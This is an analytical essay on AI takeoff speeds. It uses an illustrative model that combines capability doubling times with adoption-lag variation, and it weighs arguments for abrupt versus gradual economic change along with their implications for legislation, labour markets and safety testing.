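The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how quickly AI's capabilities improve from how quickly its impact on the world increases. Davidson's three-year figure is for capabilities. He says his framework ignores delays between developing an AI and deploying it, whereas Christiano's test counts only what companies have deployed. The same events could therefore be fast by one measure and slow by the other.

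### A model of the transition's length

A simple model can combine ability and deployment. It is only an illustration, and apart from the doubling times its inputs are invented.

Suppose AI takes over a task once the time horizon has reached the task's length and that task's adoption lag has then passed. Task lengths have a standard deviation of 4 doublings, so the middle 80% cover a factor of about 1,200, for example from five minutes to 100 hours. If the horizon doubles every d years, the dates at which AI becomes able to do the tasks have a standard deviation of 4d years. Adoption lags have a standard deviation of s years.

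If both follow a normal distribution and are independent of each other, their variances add. The middle 80% of a normal distribution is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so

length of transition = 2.56 × √((4d)² + s²)

| Doubling time of the horizon | Lags vary by s = 3 years | s = 1 year | s = 0.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 9.7 years | 6.5 years | 6.1 years |
| 4.2 months | 8.5 years | 4.4 years | 3.8 years |
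| 3.6 months | 8.3 years | 4.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 months | 7.9 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |

*Time from 10% to 90% of tasks, in an illustrative model.*

Faster gains in ability make the change much more abrupt only if adoption lags are similar. Cutting the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 shortens the transition by almost half if lags vary by half a year, but by only about 15% if they vary by three years. With lags that vary by three years, the transition would take 7.7 years even if AI learned to do every task on the same day. The average lag doesn't appear in the formula, so short lags matter only because lags that are all short can't differ by much.

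To judge how abrupt the change will be, forecasters should therefore study the differences between industries as closely as METR's trend. Existing surveys of AI use provide little information about those differences because they report how many firms use AI, not how long adoption took for each kind of work.

### Changing the assumptions

Lags could shrink for all tasks, for example because AI helps companies reorganise. If every lag becomes a year shorter, the transition starts a year earlier but lasts just as long. Halving every lag also halves the variation between them (s), which makes the transition shorter. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, cutting s from 3 years to 1.5 shortens the transition from 8.3 years to 4.9.

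Companies might also learn from their first experiences with agents and hand over later tasks sooner. Suppose the lag before a task is handed over shortens by six months for each year later that AI becomes able to do it. This halves the 4d in the formula, which has roughly the same effect as doubling the pace of AI progress. With s at half a year, the transition then takes 2.0 years at the faster doubling time and 3.3 years at the slower. With s at three years, it still takes about eight years.

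The date when AI masters a task and the delay before people hand it over may instead be positively correlated. A mistake in a three-month project usually does more damage than a mistake in a ten-minute one, so people may hesitate longest to hand over the tasks that AI masters last. If the two rose exactly in step, their standard deviations would add directly. The 8.3 years would become 10.8, and the 3.3 years would become 4.4.

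A standard deviation of four doublings could easily be too small, because the model applies one horizon to all work. In METR's comparison, computer use was more than five doublings behind software, and driving improved at a much slower rate. With a standard deviation of six doublings, the shortest transition at a 3.6-month doubling time lengthens from 3.3 years to 4.8.

A normal distribution also implies that the last few tasks pass to AI fairly quickly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) derives a different pattern from a model where data from automated work extends automation to new tasks. In that model, even if AI eventually does everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time. If that share were inversely proportional to time, going from 10% to 1% would take ten times as long as going from 100% to 10%. The 10–90% measure would miss this long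 tail, which could keep many people employed.

### Arguments for an abrupt change

If a barrier keeps companies from using some of AI's abilities, those abilities could all come into use at once when the barrier is removed. Suppose insurers refuse to cover unsupervised agents, then change their minds two years after AI becomes able to do the median task. By then, AI can do 80% of the tasks in the model if the doubling time is 7 months, or 95% if it is 3.6 months. If nothing else prevented it, companies could hand over all of those tasks within weeks.

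But other barriers usually remain. A hospital may be waiting for a change in the law and a bank for a new database, and these are unlikely to arrive in the same year. In the experiment on open-ended AI research, agents failed despite ample time, money and permission, so they had no unused ability to release. A sudden release of unused ability seems most likely within a single industry, especially software, where a few suppliers choose the default settings for many users.

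Removing the last human bottleneck could have a similar effect. If AI does a share f of a job instantly and a person does the rest as before, the person's output is multiplied by 1/(1 − f). Automating the first half of the job doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Steady progress in automation would then produce modest gains for years before output rose sharply.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains why companies might hand over several steps of a process together. In their model, a person must check the result whenever work passes from AI back to people. If AI does three steps in a row, someone checks only the last, which takes no more work than checking a single step. A company may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better, to avoid an extra check in the middle.

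Suppose a report has three steps that each take an analyst an hour by hand, and checking an AI agent's work takes the analyst half an hour. The agent succeeds at each step with probability p and redoes its part whenever a check fails, so n steps covered by one check take 30/pⁿ minutes of checking on average. While p is below 50%, the analyst spends the least time by doing everything by hand, so an improvement from 30% to 49% doesn't change how the work is divided. Just above 50%, the analyst saves the most time by giving the agent all three steps and checking twice. Above 62%, a single check at the end saves the most time.

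The analyst's own part of the work thus falls from three hours to none as the agent gets slightly better. But the total time the analyst spends on the report falls only slightly, from 180 minutes at 49% to about 174 minutes of checking at 51%. A company switches when both methods take the same amount of time, so the division of labour can change abruptly while productivity rises gradually.

Demirer and colleagues found that the steps AI does in real workflows occur in unbroken runs far more often than they would by chance. AI is also more likely to do a given kind of step when it does the steps next to it. These findings support the idea that AI does steps in chains, but they don't show that companies switch suddenly. Even if each company switches in a day, the economy will change gradually unless many companies reach their thresholds at about the same time.

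Software can also be copied instantly. Each new surgeon takes more than a decade to train, whereas a skill that a model has learned is available to all its users on the day of release. The copies need chips to run on, however, which is why Davidson includes chips in his measure. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices. If 100 million office workers each used that much on 250 days a year, the annual cost would be $60 trillion, more than half of the roughly $100 trillion that Davidson gives for world output. This makes a sudden handover of all office work implausible at present prices, but the limit is temporary because prices for a given ability will probably fall a lot.

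The feedback loop in AI research is the most common reason to expect an abrupt change, and its effect on ability could be very large. But in the model, it affects the transition only by shortening the doubling time, d. A doubling time of two months shortens the transition to 2.1 years if lags vary by half a year, but only to 7.9 years if they vary by three years. Anyone who expects the loop to transform the whole economy within a year or two also has to explain why the lags would shrink sharply.

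AI far beyond human ability might bypass slow companies, for example by founding competitors that have no old procedures to change. This seems plausible for products made entirely of software, but much less so for hospitals, power grids and courts, where a newcomer needs the same licences and buildings as everyone else.

### Arguments for a gradual change

Christiano's main argument for gradual change is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody builds it first. AI a little below human level would already transform the economy, and the final step would add comparatively little. The argument is weaker if the slightly worse version comes only a year before the full one, because companies will barely have started to use it when the full one arrives. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI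 Takeoff Speeds*.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead base their case for gradual change on slow deployment. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect transformative effects to take decades, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides separate four stages, each with its own speed limit: new methods, products based on them, early adoption by individuals, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. His historical example is the electrification of factories, where owners had to redesign the building and the flow of work before electric motors paid off.

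Narayanan and Kapoor predict in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a disappointing model shouldn't count as evidence for their view. Self-improving AI wouldn't change this, because many of the obstacles to faster impacts lie outside the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

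Their guide also says that the AI community is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, a claim that is harder to maintain after METR's findings at Anthropic. But they don't treat this as a main point of disagreement, and the argument about outside obstacles doesn't depend on it.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades is that electricity needed new wiring and new buildings, while AI agents run on computers that companies already own. Agents can also do part of the adaptation themselves, so adoption in office work could well take years rather than decades, though not where courts or licensing boards set the pace. Because firms have been slow to adopt AI so far, Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that the change will be gradual, but their estimate of "decades" depends heavily on the analogy with older technologies.

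Economists add that the slowest step can hold back the whole process. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such steps weak links. Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much weak links matter. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share x of the economy, and the output of all other tasks stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

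(1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. All cognitive work makes up about a third of the economy. If it became infinitely productive, output would rise by about 18% with σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Output would rise by 50% with σ at 0.5 and more than triple with σ at 0.75.

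They also simulate the future in a model where automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If the pattern of the whole private economy continues, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines can do every essential task. If 5% of tasks, such as running a kindergarten classroom, always need a person, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

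These results depend on shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks industries had automated in the past, a step they themselves call "heroic". They estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in the private economy, but that minimum falls to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure. The 18% also leaves out anything that displaced office workers would produce in other jobs.

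Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in what it calls Jones's fastest scenario, because it predicts earlier automation. The disagreement is largely about when the last weak links disappear, so both sides could accept the same formula and still date the growth explosion decades apart.

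Weak links give good reason to expect output to grow gradually, but little reason to expect the same of changes in work. Suppose AI took over all cognitive work within two years. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, output would rise by about 18%, far too little to count as a doubling on Christiano's test, yet people who earn a third of national income would lose their present jobs. World output is therefore a bad measure of abruptness for anyone concerned with employment.

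Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply similar reasoning to the tasks within a job. In their model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one badly done task ruins the product, just as the failure of a rubber O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better, which can raise her pay. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up the tasks AI can do will overstate how many workers it displaces.

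In their model, however, bottlenecks can also delay automation and then make it more sudden. Because each task affects the value of the others, a company may do best to automate several tasks at once or none at all, even when machines improve smoothly.

History offers some support for gradual change. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. The candidates are thousands of years old, such as the period between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, and may not be real, because nobody measured output then. Individual technologies have occasionally jumped. The transatlantic telegraph of 1866 cut the time for a message from more than a week to minutes, and cotton traders responded almost at once, but high prices limited its use. A jump in performance can therefore change one trade abruptly without changing the whole economy as quickly.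 But this history doesn't include AI that does research, so it can't rule out something new. The rarity of jumps should be a starting point, which good evidence about the feedback loop could outweigh.

### Abrupt in the laboratories, gradual outside

The commentator Richard Hanania, who considers AI a normal technology, says people who share his view look at market indicators, while those who expect a transformation listen to people in the industry. Both groups may be describing their evidence correctly, because AI laboratories and the wider economy can move at very different speeds.

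A laboratory that builds an AI system can use it the same day. Its staff know how to work with agents, it needs no customer's approval, and programs can check much of the work, so its adoption lags should be short and vary little. If they vary by three months and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the transition in the model takes 3.1 years, compared with 8.3 years for an economy whose lags vary by three years. If the feedback loop cuts the doubling time to two months, the transition takes 1.8 years in the laboratory but still takes 7.9 years in the economy.

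Davidson's simulations seem to contradict this. AI takes a median of 4.3 years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks in AI research to 100%, compared with 2.9 years in the general economy. AI research takes longer because its automation starts earlier, when progress is still slow. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks elsewhere, it can already do most research tasks. Davidson also leaves out deployment delays, so his figure for the economy is closer to a minimum.

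How long a laboratory can race ahead depends on how much it needs the outside world. *Lab vs. Life* calls this a basic difference between *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges in a relatively isolated laboratory, and *AI as Normal Technology*, in which inventors need feedback from real use to make further progress. The evidence so far fits a mixture of the two. Laboratories can improve their systems' coding without customers, because programs can check the code, but broader skills such as advising a client may require feedback from real use.

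### What each case leaves time for

The transition model also shows how much of the change would happen before a slow institution could act. The table assumes that legislators start work on a law when AI does 10% of the tasks and that the law takes effect three years later.

| Doubling time and variation in lags | Length of transition | Tasks handed over in the busiest year | Share handed over when the law takes effect |
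|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, 3 years | 9.7 years | 10% | 31% |
| 3.6 months, 3 years | 8.3 years | 12% | 36% |
| 7 months, 0.5 years | 6.1 years | 17% | 49% |
| 3.6 months, 0.5 years | 3.3 years | 30% | 85% |

*Illustrative, from the same model.*

In the two slower cases, the law takes effect while people still do most of the work, and legislators have time to correct it. In the fastest case, it takes effect when the change is nearly over. A government that expects the fastest case would have to pass rules in advance that apply automatically once a measurement reaches a set threshold, and accept that those rules will fit the actual situation badly.

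Labour markets would struggle even in the slower cases. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. A transition of 8.3 years moves 12% of tasks to AI in its busiest year, about five times what retirement alone could absorb. New tasks and higher demand could make up some of the difference, and most people would have time to retrain once. If 30% of tasks moved in one year, many people would retrain for work that AI had taken over by the time they finished.

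Safety testing has to keep up with how fast models improve inside the laboratories, so a gradual change in the economy helps little. During a 90-day test, the time horizon of the newest models grows by about 60% if it doubles every 4.2 months, and almost threefold if it doubles every two months. At the faster rate, the test result would describe a model far weaker than the one in training. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, with no single moment at which somebody could notice and object. That would make late test results more dangerous.

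*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during the transition is worth more than time before it. This makes sense for testing, because researchers can then study systems close to the ones that worry them. The post also argues that the transition is more likely to be slow if advanced AI arrives soon. Davidson's model implies the reverse. If such AI is easy to develop, the gap between automating 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks is smaller, and companies can cover much of it by using a larger share of the world's chips. It would therefore be unwise to rush AI development in the hope of a slower transition.

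Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up risks such as misuse. Raising output requires improving nearly every step of production, but an attacker who uses AI to hack the financial system has to damage only one part of it. Attackers also don't have to wait for a committee's approval or a change in liability law, so attacks can improve as fast as the models do, while banks and hospitals update their defences at the pace of the wider economy.
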